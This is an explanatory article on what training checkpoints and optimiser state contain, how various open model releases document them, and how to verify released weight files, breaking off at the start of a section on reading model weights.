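# Training checkpoints and optimiser state in released models: what they reveal and why weights alone rarely explain behaviour

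## What a training run saves

A training checkpoint is a copy of a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes, saved during training. Optimiser state is a second set of numbers, which the training algorithm carries from one weight update to the next. Large training runs can last for weeks on hundreds of processors, some of which will fail, so developers save both to disk in order to resume training. Most developers who release a language model make an open-weight release, publishing the final weights but not the training data or the record of training. A few also publish earlier checkpoints, and fewer still publish optimiser state. The final weights are enough to run the model, but whether they are enough to explain it depends on what counts as an explanation and on what happens to the weights during training.

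### One training step

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Ordinary text needs no separate labels for training, since the next token is already on the page. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

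Training processes the text in batches. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained sixteen research models on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens per batch. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024) divides the work on each batch into three operations. A forward pass produces the predictions and the loss. A backward pass computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, then adjusts every weight a little. In the simplest case, it lowers weights whose gradient is positive and raises those whose gradient is negative. One round of these three operations is a training step. Each Pythia model was trained for 143,000 steps, on about 300 billion tokens in total.

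A model's behaviours, such as politeness, skill at arithmetic or a tendency to make a particular mistake, are the net effect of the many small changes this loop makes to a very large number of weights. No single line of the training code corresponds to any of them.

### How Adam changes a weight

The simplest optimiser multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. This works poorly when gradients are noisy from batch to batch and differ widely in size from weight to weight. Adam, the update rule that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, deals with both problems by keeping two running averages for every weight. Here is the update for one weight w with gradient g at step t, in the common variant AdamW:

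```
m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g           running average of the gradient
v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²          running average of the squared gradient
m̂ = m / (1 − β1^t)              bias correction
v̂ = v / (1 − β2^t)              bias correction
w ← w − α·m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − α·λ·w    step, then weight decay
```

The constants β1 and β2 lie between 0 and 1 and set how slowly old gradients fade. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. For example, with β1 = 0.9, m is only a tenth of the gradient after one step. Dividing by 1 − 0.9 restores the full value, and the correction becomes negligible as t grows. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

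In the last line, α is the learning rate. Because the formula divides m̂ by the square root of v̂, multiplying every gradient by a hundred leaves the step unchanged. Kingma and Ba point out that α is therefore roughly the furthest a weight can move in one step. A weight moves by nearly α when successive gradients agree in sign and by much less when they conflict.

The term α·λ·w is weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. Programmers used to get a similar effect by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that Adam also divides this penalty by √v̂, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less. AdamW applies the decay without that division. The effect of a λ value in a configuration file depends on the implementation. Loshchilov and Hutter multiplied the decay only by a schedule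 factor, but *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes that the PyTorch software library also scales it by the learning rate, as in the formula above.

Kingma and Ba suggested α = 0.001, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. Language model training often uses a shorter average for v. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) reports β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and λ = 0.1 for an 8-billion-weight model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models. The learning rate follows a schedule. In the 8-billion-weight run, it rose over the first 2,000 of 24,000 steps and then fell to a thousandth of its peak.

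In this example, a weight starts at 0.5 and three batches give it gradients of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2. The settings are α = 0.001 (held fixed), β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and λ = 0.1.

| Step | g | m | v | m̂ | √v̂ | m̂/√v̂ | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0200 | 0.00200 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 1.000 | 0.498950 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0280 | 0.00240 | 0.1474 | 0.1569 | 0.939 | 0.497961 |
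| 3 | −0.2 | 0.0052 | 0.00428 | 0.0192 | 0.1732 | 0.111 | 0.497800 |

At step 1 the gradient term lowers the weight by 0.001 and decay lowers it by 0.00005. At step 3 the gradient is negative, which on its own would raise the weight, but the weight falls again because m still contains enough of the two earlier gradients to outweigh the new one. If the machine had crashed after step 2 and the engineers had restarted from the weight alone, with m, v and the step count back at zero, the same batch would have produced a ratio of −1 and raised the weight to 0.498911.

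### What a complete saved state holds

An exact restart therefore needs everything that influences the next step. For a run with Adam in the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, that comes to:

- the weights in a 16-bit format, which the forward and backward passes use
- a 32-bit copy of the same weights, to which the optimiser applies its changes
- m and v for every weight
- the step count and the position in the learning-rate schedule
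- the state of the random-number generators
- the position in the training data

The 32-bit copy is needed because a single update can be too small to change a 16-bit weight. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 0.5 are about 0.002 apart. The change at step 3 in the table was only 0.00016, so rounding would erase it if it were added to a bfloat16 weight, and would erase the next change too. In the 32-bit copy, such changes accumulate until they are large enough to alter the 16-bit value. A release of 16-bit weights therefore contains rounded versions of the numbers that training was adjusting, and nobody can recover the lost digits from the release.

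Leaving out the last two items does subtler damage. A run that restarts without its place in the data may repeat or skip some text, and its weights will drift from those the uninterrupted run would have produced. *CropCop* (2026), which describes an image model for plant diseases that had to train in short sessions, lists a sample offset, the random-number generators and a fingerprint of the configuration among the things to save, to keep an interrupted run from "silently becoming a different experiment". *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimiser state essential to a successful restart, which is true if success means continuing the same run. Training can also start from the weights alone, with m and v set to zero, but that is a new run.

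Hugging Face's *SmolLM2 nanotron checkpoints* contain folders named model, optimizer, lr_scheduler and random, along with configuration and metadata files. The company offers two checkpoints for each model size, one from the end of training and one from just before the learning rate began its final decay, so that others can continue training at the rate used before the decay.

Engineers say "checkpoint" for this whole bundle, while people who publish models often mean the weights alone. An intermediate checkpoint records the weights at a known step, and a series of them traces the path to the final weights. The final optimiser state does not summarise that path, because old gradients fade out of both averages. With β2 = 0.95, a gradient's contribution to v drops to about a third after 20 steps, which at Pythia's batch size cover some 42 million tokens out of 300 billion. With β2 = 0.999,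 the same drop takes about 1,000 steps. (*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025), which reuses v after training to measure how sensitive a model is to each weight, gives about 10,000 steps, but 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is already down to 0.37.) In both cases, the final m and v reflect the last stretch of training and cannot replace checkpoints that nobody kept.

### How large the files are

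In a model with 7 billion weights, the weights take up 14 GB at 2 bytes each. The 32-bit copy, m and v each add 4 bytes per weight, or 84 GB in total. The whole state is therefore 98 GB, which matches the rule of thumb in *FastPersist* of about 14 bytes per weight; the schedule, the random-number state and the data position add very little. Some accounts give 16 bytes instead. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), for example, counts the memory used during training, which includes 2 bytes per weight for the gradient. A checkpoint saved after the optimiser step does not need the gradient, because the next batch produces a new one.

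Papers define "optimiser state" differently. Rajbhandari and colleagues include the 32-bit weights, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) lists those weights separately, which leaves 8 bytes per parameter for Adam's two averages.

The Pythia project kept 154 checkpoints per model: the starting weights, one for every thousandth step, and ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. For a 7-billion-weight model, 154 sets of 16-bit weights take up about 2.2 TB, and the same number of complete training states would need about 15 TB. Storage is therefore a reason to keep fewer checkpoints, but it hardly explains withholding a single 98 GB final state from a model that took weeks to train on a cluster.

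These totals depend on the optimiser and the number format. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) describes earlier work that stores Adam's averages in 8 bits instead of 32, which would shrink m and v in the example from 56 GB to roughly 14 GB.

Some optimisers, such as Muon, never compute a v. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, Muon is becoming the usual choice for leading models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5. It treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of handling them one by one. It keeps a running average of the gradient, called the momentum, and orthogonalises it before each update. This evens out the strengths of the different directions in the matrix so that a few of them cannot dominate the step. The momentum is as large as the weight matrix, as *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026) notes, but it is the only optimiser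 state Muon stores. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) puts the saving at half of Adam's state, or about 14 GB for a 7-billion-weight model in 32-bit numbers. The fraction is right, but 7 billion numbers at 4 bytes each take up 28 GB.

PyTorch's documentation recommends Muon only for the two-dimensional weight matrices of the hidden layers, and a standard method such as AdamW for the rest, including the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. The optimiser state from such a run contains m and v for the embeddings and a few other weights, but only momentum for most of the network. An analysis that relies on v therefore has no v to use for most of the network.

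### Pretraining, mid-training, post-training

Developers run the training loop in several stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Pretraining is by far the longest stage and uses broad text, mostly from the web. It covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Mid-training follows, and for Olmo 3 it used 100 billion tokens, before another 50 or 100 billion accustomed the model to long documents. The term "mid-training" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists better data, a changed learning-rate schedule and longer texts as its ingredients, so the long-document phase would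 also count. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, typically through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if they earn a reward, for example by solving a maths problem correctly.

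Each stage has its own final weights, which may not come directly from a training step. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, the team ran mid-training twice in parallel, then merged models and evaluated the results before choosing the weights for the next stage. Merged weights are usually an average of several sets. Because no optimiser step produced them, they have no m or v of their own.

### Three questions about a behaviour

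Suppose a model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she". Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know *what the model will do* in other cases, such as whether it writes "she" for most nurses, whether it still does so when the nurse is called Peter, and what happens in Spanish. Anyone who has the weights can find out by running the model on enough sentences, without knowing how it works internally.

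The person may instead want to know *how the model computes its output*. This concerns activations, which are the values the network produces while processing a particular input, and the components that carry information from the word "nurse" to the choice of pronoun. The weights and the input determine all of this, but it is hard to work out because there are billions of weights and none are labelled.

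A finished model may reveal little about why training produced the computation it did, which is a question about the model's history. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compares two runs, one with twice the peak learning rate of the other. After 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training, they scored 73.8 and 73.9 on the same suite of tests, although the run with the higher rate scored 2.8 points higher on a separate maths test. The suite's scores alone don't show which schedule produced which model. To learn what the data contributed, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of a training run with most pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones, and a measure of gender bias fell. This required an intermediate checkpoint, the data and the training code.

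Answering one of these questions seldom answers the others. An engineer can predict a model's pronouns accurately without knowing which components choose them. A researcher who has found those components still does not know whether they were formed by web text early in pretraining or by a few thousand example answers at the end. And a developer who has every training document and knows exactly when each was used still has to run the model to see which pronouns it writes.

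## Taking stock of a release and checking its files

Biderman and colleagues could change the pronouns and repeat the end of a training run because they had trained the model themselves and kept everything. Anyone else depends on what the developer published, and the label "open" is a poor guide to that because developers use it both for a single file of weights and for a nearly complete training record. The best-known definition of open-source AI once called for checkpoints and optimiser state, but its publisher has since made them optional.

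### What the definitions ask for

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has drafted one for AI. To qualify, a release must include the "preferred form to make modifications", meaning the materials a developer would want to work from. Under draft 0.0.7, the model part of a release "should include" checkpoints from key stages of training and the final optimiser state, where applicable. Draft 0.0.8 changed this to "might include" and gave both items only as an example.

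The Open Source Initiative kept that wording in version 1.0, although the neighbouring clauses are much firmer. A release must include the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". But such a system would have different weights and perhaps different quirks, so it would be of limited help in explaining why the original model writes "she" after "nurse".

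Even draft 0.0.7 required less than its wording suggests. Its checklist had rows for the architecture and the parameters but none for checkpoints or optimiser state, so a reviewer using it would not have looked for them. The Initiative based the checklist on *The Model Openness Framework*, a March 2024 paper that splits a release into components and sorts releases into three classes. The lowest class requires little more than the weights, the architecture and some documentation. The highest, "open science", also requires the training data. A class is more informative than a yes or no, but two releases in the same class can still differ in how many checkpoints they include.

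The EU AI Act requires less of an open release because it uses openness for a different purpose. Article 53 exempts providers of general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and downstream developers if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The exemption does not mention checkpoints or optimiser state, so an open-weight release can qualify without them.

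### Should a definition require these files?

The final weights are enough for many modifications. Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source programme offices, list objections to the Definition, including that people have made thousands of derivatives of Meta's Llama without its training code. By the same reasoning, they hardly needed its optimiser state. The SmolLM2 files partly answer this objection, because Hugging Face published them so that others could continue pretraining, which is also a modification. The larger gap is that the objection leaves out explanation, since people could fine-tune Llama without knowing when it learned something or from what.

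The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that even a system's creators find training hard to replicate reliably, and gives this as a reason why AI needs its own definition. It is also a reason to publish checkpoints. If a second run does not reproduce the weights of the first, code and data cannot replace an intermediate state that nobody kept. For example, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) reran the early training of its 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model from the official step-0 weights. Ai2 warns on the page for *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* that "Performance may differ slightly" from the original.

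Checkpoints do not replace data either. In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S with its training data, and outsiders found rephrased test questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, in that data. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, the consortium had selected benchmark questions labelled "train", and GPQA's entire test set carries that label on Hugging Face. The model's score on the affected tasks had risen from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, which looked no different from its progress on other tests. Someone with every checkpoint and score but no data would probably have missed the problem.

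Developers themselves object to the cost of releasing complete training states. EleutherAI, the non-profit behind Pythia, has these for its models but does "not serve them at scale", because the optimiser states are large and it expects less demand for them. That expectation is hard to test, since people rarely build methods around files they cannot download. The size is a real burden, however, for a full series of checkpoints. The developers of Prelude 9B, a European model from late 2026, saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps. Over the whole run, that comes to about 9 TB of weights, or about 63 TB of complete training states. A rule could avoid most of this cost by requiring only a few checkpoints and one final optimiser state.

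Privacy is a strong argument against requiring developers to release training data, but a weaker one against requiring checkpoints. The Initiative lets developers withhold data they cannot legally share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail. The OSPO Alliance's slides quote a stricter position from the Free Software Foundation, which would classify a system with private medical data as nonfree, though perhaps ethically excusable to use. A checkpoint does not contain the records, but it could reproduce a passage that the model had memorised and later lost, so a hospital might reasonably release its final weights and withhold the earlier ones. That argument hardly applies to a model trained on public web text.

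Competition is another consideration. According to the same slides, none of the top commercial releases meets the Definition, and a stricter rule might not change that. Developers might respond to one by publishing less, or by dropping the word "open". Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, already doubts that users can "rely on the generosity of certain labs" for open models in the coming years. But Eric Xing, the founder of Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that openness and competitive performance "are not mutually exclusive". He cited K2 Horizon, a family of six models that IFM released in September 2026. The largest competes with open-weight models in IFM's own tests, but IFM had not yet published that model's earlier checkpoints when it made the comparison.

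On balance, a standard for explaining models must require these files, although a definition meant to protect the right to modify a model can leave them optional. So far, the Initiative, the EU and the Framework have all written for purposes other than explaining models.

### What the releases contain

The table covers releases from 2023 to late 2026. K2 Diamond is a 65-billion-weight model from LLM360, an initiative to release language models with their full training record. The OpenEuroLLM consortium, which trained Prelude 9B, began work in February 2025 with EU co-funding, according to IlSoftware.it's *L'Europa pubblica Prelude 9B*. Olala mini, from OVHcloud, represents ordinary open-weight releases. "Look up" marks items that readers should confirm in the developer's file list before relying on them.

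| Release | Final weights | Earlier checkpoints | Optimiser state | Training data | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | yes | 154 per model, counting the final one | exists, not offered at scale | public | test scores by step |
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | yes | yes, labelled by stage | look up | public | look up |
| LLM360 K2 Diamond | yes | all that the team saved | look up | exact pretraining data | yes |
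| SmolLM2 training files | yes | one per size, before the final decay | yes, at both points | look up | look up |
| K2 Horizon 7B | yes | yes | not in IFM's list | public, or a recipe | announced |
| K2 Horizon 375B (4 September 2026) | yes | promised | not in IFM's list | promised | announced |
| Prelude 9B | yes | yes, before and after the decay | not among the listed files | all but the final phase | yes |
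| Olala mini | yes | none listed | none listed | none listed | none listed |

Pythia is the oldest of these and still the easiest to use for comparisons, because EleutherAI designed it for research and advises against deploying it. The page for *Pythia-70M* describes two sets of eight models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained one set on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text from 22 sources, and the other on a copy of the Pile without duplicate documents. Within each set, every model trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between the smallest and largest models at step 3,000 cannot come from the text they had processed by then. Each run made just under one pass through the full Pile or about one and a half passes through the shorter version. Users can therefore also compare two models of the same size that trained on the same document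 a different number of times.

The Olmo models have less of this symmetry but cover more of a modern training pipeline. Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* has separate checkpoint series for pretraining, mid-training and the long-document phase. The Olmo 3 team promises "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency", which Wolfe quotes with approval in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*. The promise does not make clear whether "checkpoint" includes the optimiser state.

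Published files can also become hard to find. Ai2 released the first OLMo-7B in February 2024. A year later, in *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*, the user rahuln (2025) asked for help resuming training from its intermediate checkpoints with the optimiser state included. The user had found instructions and a list of file paths only in an older version of the project's README, and reported that they did not seem to work with the OLMo training code. The files may still have existed, but a training state is useful only with code that can read it, and the code had since changed. It is safer to download such files early and keep the matching version of the code.

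Public logs sometimes help researchers work out which files once existed. The run page for Ai2's *OLMo 1.7 7B anneal* gives the storage path of the step 477,000 checkpoint from which the run started, and the run's name includes "resume_optimizer". This suggests that Ai2 restored the optimiser state instead of resetting it. That choice affects the first steps of the run and can't be determined from the final weights. However, the path leads to Ai2's own storage, so outsiders may not be able to download the file.

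K2 Horizon shows why an inventory should start from the individual model pages. In its 3 September launch announcement, IFM's parent university, MBZUAI (2026), described every model as fully open, with weights, code, training data and methodology. Reuters added intermediate checkpoints to the list. IFM was more cautious on its own pages. IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* lists intermediate checkpoints as released. On 4 September, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* offered only the final checkpoint and said the earlier checkpoints, data and training code would come later, although the top of the page already had headings for the code and data. IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* contained a "Stage1" model, with the final checkpoint still to come. So on launch day the six models were in at least three different states of completeness.

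The word "data" needs the same careful reading. In its longer announcement, IFM promised "training data or detailed data-construction recipes", with recipes provided for text it is not allowed to redistribute. A researcher may be able to build a similar dataset from a recipe, but cannot search the recipe for the sentence that caused a particular error in a model.

OpenEuroLLM's release of Prelude has a gap of this kind in the last part of training. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the release of 2 December included checkpoints from before and after the phase in which the learning rate fell, but the consortium was still preparing the data from that phase, which covers about 2 trillion of the model's 10 trillion tokens. Researchers can measure what changed between the two checkpoints, but they cannot yet trace a change to particular documents.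 A page that OpenEuroLLM published during training gives Adam's settings in full (β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95, λ = 0.1). It also lists the files in each checkpoint, which include the configuration, weights, tokeniser and sample outputs but not m or v.

Olala mini is the simplest case. According to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*, the release consists of weights, technical specifications and documents for compliance with the AI Act, under an Apache 2.0 licence. OVHcloud calls this open source, but based on ITPro's description it would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires training code and an account of the data. A model can count as open under the EU's exemption without either.

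Third-party inventories are a useful cross-check. For each release, the European Open Source AI Index has separate entries for the data and weights of the base model and of the finished model. For K2-Think-V2, a reasoning model from LLM360, both data entries link to the same collection page for its base model, *K2-V2* (2025). A filled-in entry therefore means that someone found a link, and the user still has to open it to check which files are there.

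### Checking the files

Files in a release can have the right names but the wrong contents. Someone may have uploaded the same checkpoint twice, or put one run's weights under another run's name. A model loaded from such a file usually works, but a plot of its behaviour over training will show a plateau or a sudden change that never happened.

The first precaution is to fix exactly which version of the files a study uses. On Hugging Face, each Pythia checkpoint has its own branch, such as `step3000`. A repository's owner can point a branch at new files at any time, but a commit identifier always refers to one exact version. IFM advises K2 Horizon users to specify a tag when reproducibility matters, and its instructions for running the 7B model specify the full commit. A program that names no revision gets the `main` branch, which for K2 Horizon 7B holds the default finished model, not the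 base model. OpenEuroLLM kept `main` empty while Prelude was training, so that such a program would fail instead of loading an arbitrary checkpoint.

A model's repository can change even after the model is finished. The history of EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* shows nine commits by four contributors, including one in which a conversion program added a second copy of the weights in a newer file format. Two people who loaded "Pythia-2.8B" may therefore have read different files, depending on the date and their software. The copies should match, but no one can be sure without comparing them.

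The next step is to compute a hash of every weight file, for example with SHA-256. This function turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single byte produces a completely different string. Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file, as on the page where a user shares an optimiser file for a small OLMo model (zuol, in *OLMo-300M-mod-1 / optim.pt*). If the hash of a downloaded file differs from the displayed one, the download is damaged. A match proves only that the download is identical to the file on the server, which may itself be wrong.

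Because the site publishes the hashes, a user can search a whole series for duplicates without downloading any weights:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

api = HfApi()
repo = "EleutherAI/pythia-2.8b"
seen = {}
for ref in api.list_repo_refs(repo).branches:
    info = api.model_info(repo, revision=ref.target_commit,
                          files_metadata=True)
    for f in info.siblings:
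        if f.lfs and f.rfilename.endswith((".safetensors", ".bin")):
            seen.setdefault(f.lfs.sha256, []).append((ref.name, f.rfilename))

for digest, places in seen.items():
    if len(places) > 1:
        print(digest[:12], places)
```

The program lists every weight file that appears under more than one branch. Two different training steps should never share a weight file, because Adam and weight decay change nearly every weight at each step. Rounding to 16 bits hides some of these changes, but it cannot hide all of them across billions of weights and a thousand steps. Some matches are harmless, such as the one between `step143000` and `main`, which EleutherAI states are the same checkpoint. A mismatch between those two would be a warning sign.

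The reverse inference is weaker. Two files with different hashes may still contain the same weights, since a different file format or a changed line of metadata is enough to alter the hash. To rule this out, the user has to load both files and compare the numbers. That comparison also catches errors that hashes miss. A convenient measure is the relative distance between two checkpoints A and B:

```
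d(A, B) = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖
```

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights in A. The distance is 0 for identical weights and about 1.4 (the square root of 2) for two unrelated sets of similar size, because unrelated weight vectors are nearly at right angles. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run should be much closer than that, and the distance should change gradually as the learning rate rises and falls. The distance is best computed separately for each weight matrix, since a fault in one layer can be hard to notice in the total.

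Suppose A, B and C are the checkpoints at steps 50,000, 51,000 and 52,000. If B comes from another run, its distances from A and C will both be large, while the distance between A and C will look normal. If the model changed abruptly between A and B, C will also be far from A. The third checkpoint is needed to distinguish these cases because A and B are far apart in both.

Adam moves a weight by at most roughly α, the learning rate, in one step, so α gives a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move over a given number of steps. For Pythia-2.8B, α ends at a tenth of its peak of 0.00016, so no weight should move by much more than 0.016 in the last 1,000 steps, and most will move far less.

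Users should compare files of the same numerical type. The FP8 version of K2 Horizon 375B stores some layers in 8 bits, so it differs from the 16-bit original even though both represent the same checkpoint. File size is another quick test, but it is sometimes ambiguous. The OLMo optimiser file mentioned above is 2.88 GB, which would fit a model with 360 million weights if the file holds only m and v (8 bytes per weight), or 240 million if it also holds the 32-bit weights (12 bytes per weight). The repository's name gives the model's size as 300 million, midway between the two, so the user has to open the file to see what it contains.

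Automatic counts can mislead too. Hugging Face lists 95.6 million parameters for Pythia-70M, while EleutherAI gives 70.4 million. The difference of 25.2 million matches six tables of 2,048 by 2,048 entries, one per layer. Tables of that shape are fixed masks that block attention to later tokens, and training never changes them. Someone who included them when comparing checkpoints would find that a quarter of the counted values were identical in every checkpoint.

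Last, the user runs each checkpoint on the same sample of text and computes the loss. This is the slowest check, but it is the only one that tests whether the files work as a model. At step 0, the loss should be close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, because an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over all tokens. EleutherAI's parameter counts imply a vocabulary of 50,304 entries for Pythia-70M, which gives a loss of about 10.8. The loss should fall smoothly over later checkpoints and roughly follow the developer's own log, if there is one. An exact match is unlikely, because developers usually record the loss on training batches.

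Some developers supply reference results. EleutherAI publishes Pythia's test scores by model and training step. OpenEuroLLM includes 144 sample outputs with every Prelude checkpoint, completing four unfinished sentences in each of 36 languages. It produced them by always choosing the most probable token, so a user who does the same should get the same text, apart from occasional differences caused by hardware rounding. If a checkpoint loaded badly, for example with its layers in the wrong order, its output would differ from the samples within a few words.

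### Wrong labels and suspected faults

A checkpoint's label can mislead even when the file is correct. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models twice. In the first version, the models now called 160M, 410M and 1.4B used batches of about 4 million tokens, and the others used 2 million. At the larger batch size, 300 billion tokens take only 71,500 updates, but EleutherAI labelled those checkpoints on the same 143,000-step scale as the rest. "Step 1000" of the old 410M model was therefore saved after 500 updates. The label still matches the number of tokens, but anyone who used it to count optimiser updates would get twice the true number. Every model in the retrained suite uses the smaller batch, so the problem affects only the old files and papers that used them.

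EleutherAI also renamed the models in January 2023, when it began to count all the weights, including the embeddings. The 19M model became 70M, and the 13B became 12B. A result for "Pythia-13B" in an early paper therefore comes from the first version of what is now the 12B model. In that version, the learning rate fell to zero instead of to a tenth of its peak.

OpenEuroLLM's labels are harder to misread. Each Prelude branch name includes the number of iterations, which the consortium converts to tokens as iterations × 2,048 sequences × 4,096 tokens. The branch `iter_0124800` is therefore at about 1.05 trillion tokens. Ai2 includes both the step and the token count in OLMo 2 checkpoint names, such as `stage1-step10000-tokens21B`. The stage is also needed because "step 10,000" alone could refer to pretraining or to a later phase.

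The same Ai2 label can refer to two different sets of weights. The original run of OLMo 2 1B and its early-training rerun both have checkpoints for steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. The step-0 weights should be identical because Ai2 started the rerun from them, but the other three pairs should differ. A study that took its early checkpoints from the rerun and its later ones from the original would join two runs at an arbitrary point, and d(A, B) would probably jump there.

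Another Ai2 repository may contain a duplicate checkpoint. On the discussion page for *OLMo-7B-0424-hf*, a user asked whether the checkpoint labelled `step115000-tokens482B` was identical to the main model. If it was, a plot of the model's progress would wrongly show it reaching its final ability after 482 billion tokens, about a quarter of the way through its 2 trillion. The user's question doesn't prove the files are duplicates, but comparing their weights would show whether they are.

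Three other suspected faults remain unconfirmed. Some copies of the Pythia-2.8B checkpoints may be corrupted, and 10 of 40 intermediate checkpoints of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, may be byte-for-byte identical. The repositories for two small later additions to Pythia, with 14 and 31 million weights, may have held models trained on different data than their names implied. EleutherAI's list of changes to the Pythia suite mentions neither Pythia problem. A 2024 copy of the project's README at Ecosyste.ms lists the 14M and 31M models as "Standard", the term for training on the full Pile, and doesn't mention a mix-up.

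Users can test the first two suspicions themselves. Comparing forty hashes would settle the BLOOM question, and a corrupted Pythia file should have an unusual loss or an unusual distance from neighbouring checkpoints. The third is harder to test, because a model trained on the wrong version of the Pile would still have valid files, distinct hashes, smoothly changing distances between checkpoints and a plausible loss. If EleutherAI had uploaded the same weights under two names, matching hashes would reveal it. Otherwise, users need the training data to test which version the model learned from.

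## Explaining an output from the final weights

If the files pass every check and the user has the right weights, those weights in one sense already explain everything the model does. Together with the input and the inference code (the program that runs the model), they determine the probability of every possible next token. Earlier checkpoints and optimiser state play no part in this computation. Random sampling and small hardware differences can change the text, but they add no hidden mechanism. A researcher can print any intermediate value, change a single weight, and rerun the same sentence as often as needed. If the model writes "she" after a sentence about a nurse, a complete list of the multiplications and additions that led there is a correct account of how it did so.

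That list would have about 14 billion entries per token for a model with 7 billion weights. To find out what the model would write if the nurse were called Peter, the researcher would have to produce a second list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to replace the long list with a short description that is still true of the model.

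### A network small enough to read

Even in a network with two neurons, one weight can contribute to several functions, and different sets of weights can compute the same function. This makes a short description harder to find. The network below takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes three logic functions: AND (both inputs are 1), OR (at least one is) and XOR (exactly one is).

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
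h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

AND = h2
OR  = h1 − h2
XOR = h1 − 2·h2
```

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 responds only when both are. The weight from x1 to h2 is 1. If a researcher sets it to 0, h2 stays at 0 for all four input combinations, and all three functions give the wrong output when both inputs are on: AND drops from 1 to 0, OR rises from 1 to 2, and XOR rises from 0 to 2. Someone who had studied only XOR would correctly say that this weight prevents a false "yes" when both inputs are on, but would miss its role in AND and OR.

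The same function can also come from different weights. Multiplying everything that goes into h2 by ten and dividing everything that comes out of it by ten leaves all the outputs exactly as they were, so the size of a weight says little about its importance. There is also a different way to compute XOR:

```
g1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
g2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
XOR = g1 + g2
```

Here g1 responds when only x1 is on and g2 when only x2 is, and neither counts how many inputs are on. This comparing network gives the same XOR answers as the counting network on all four inputs, so testing those inputs can't distinguish them. Anyone who reads the weights can see the difference and find an input that exposes it. If both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. This is an advantage of having the weights rather than only the outputs, but it depends on being able to read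 them.

### Starting from the weights

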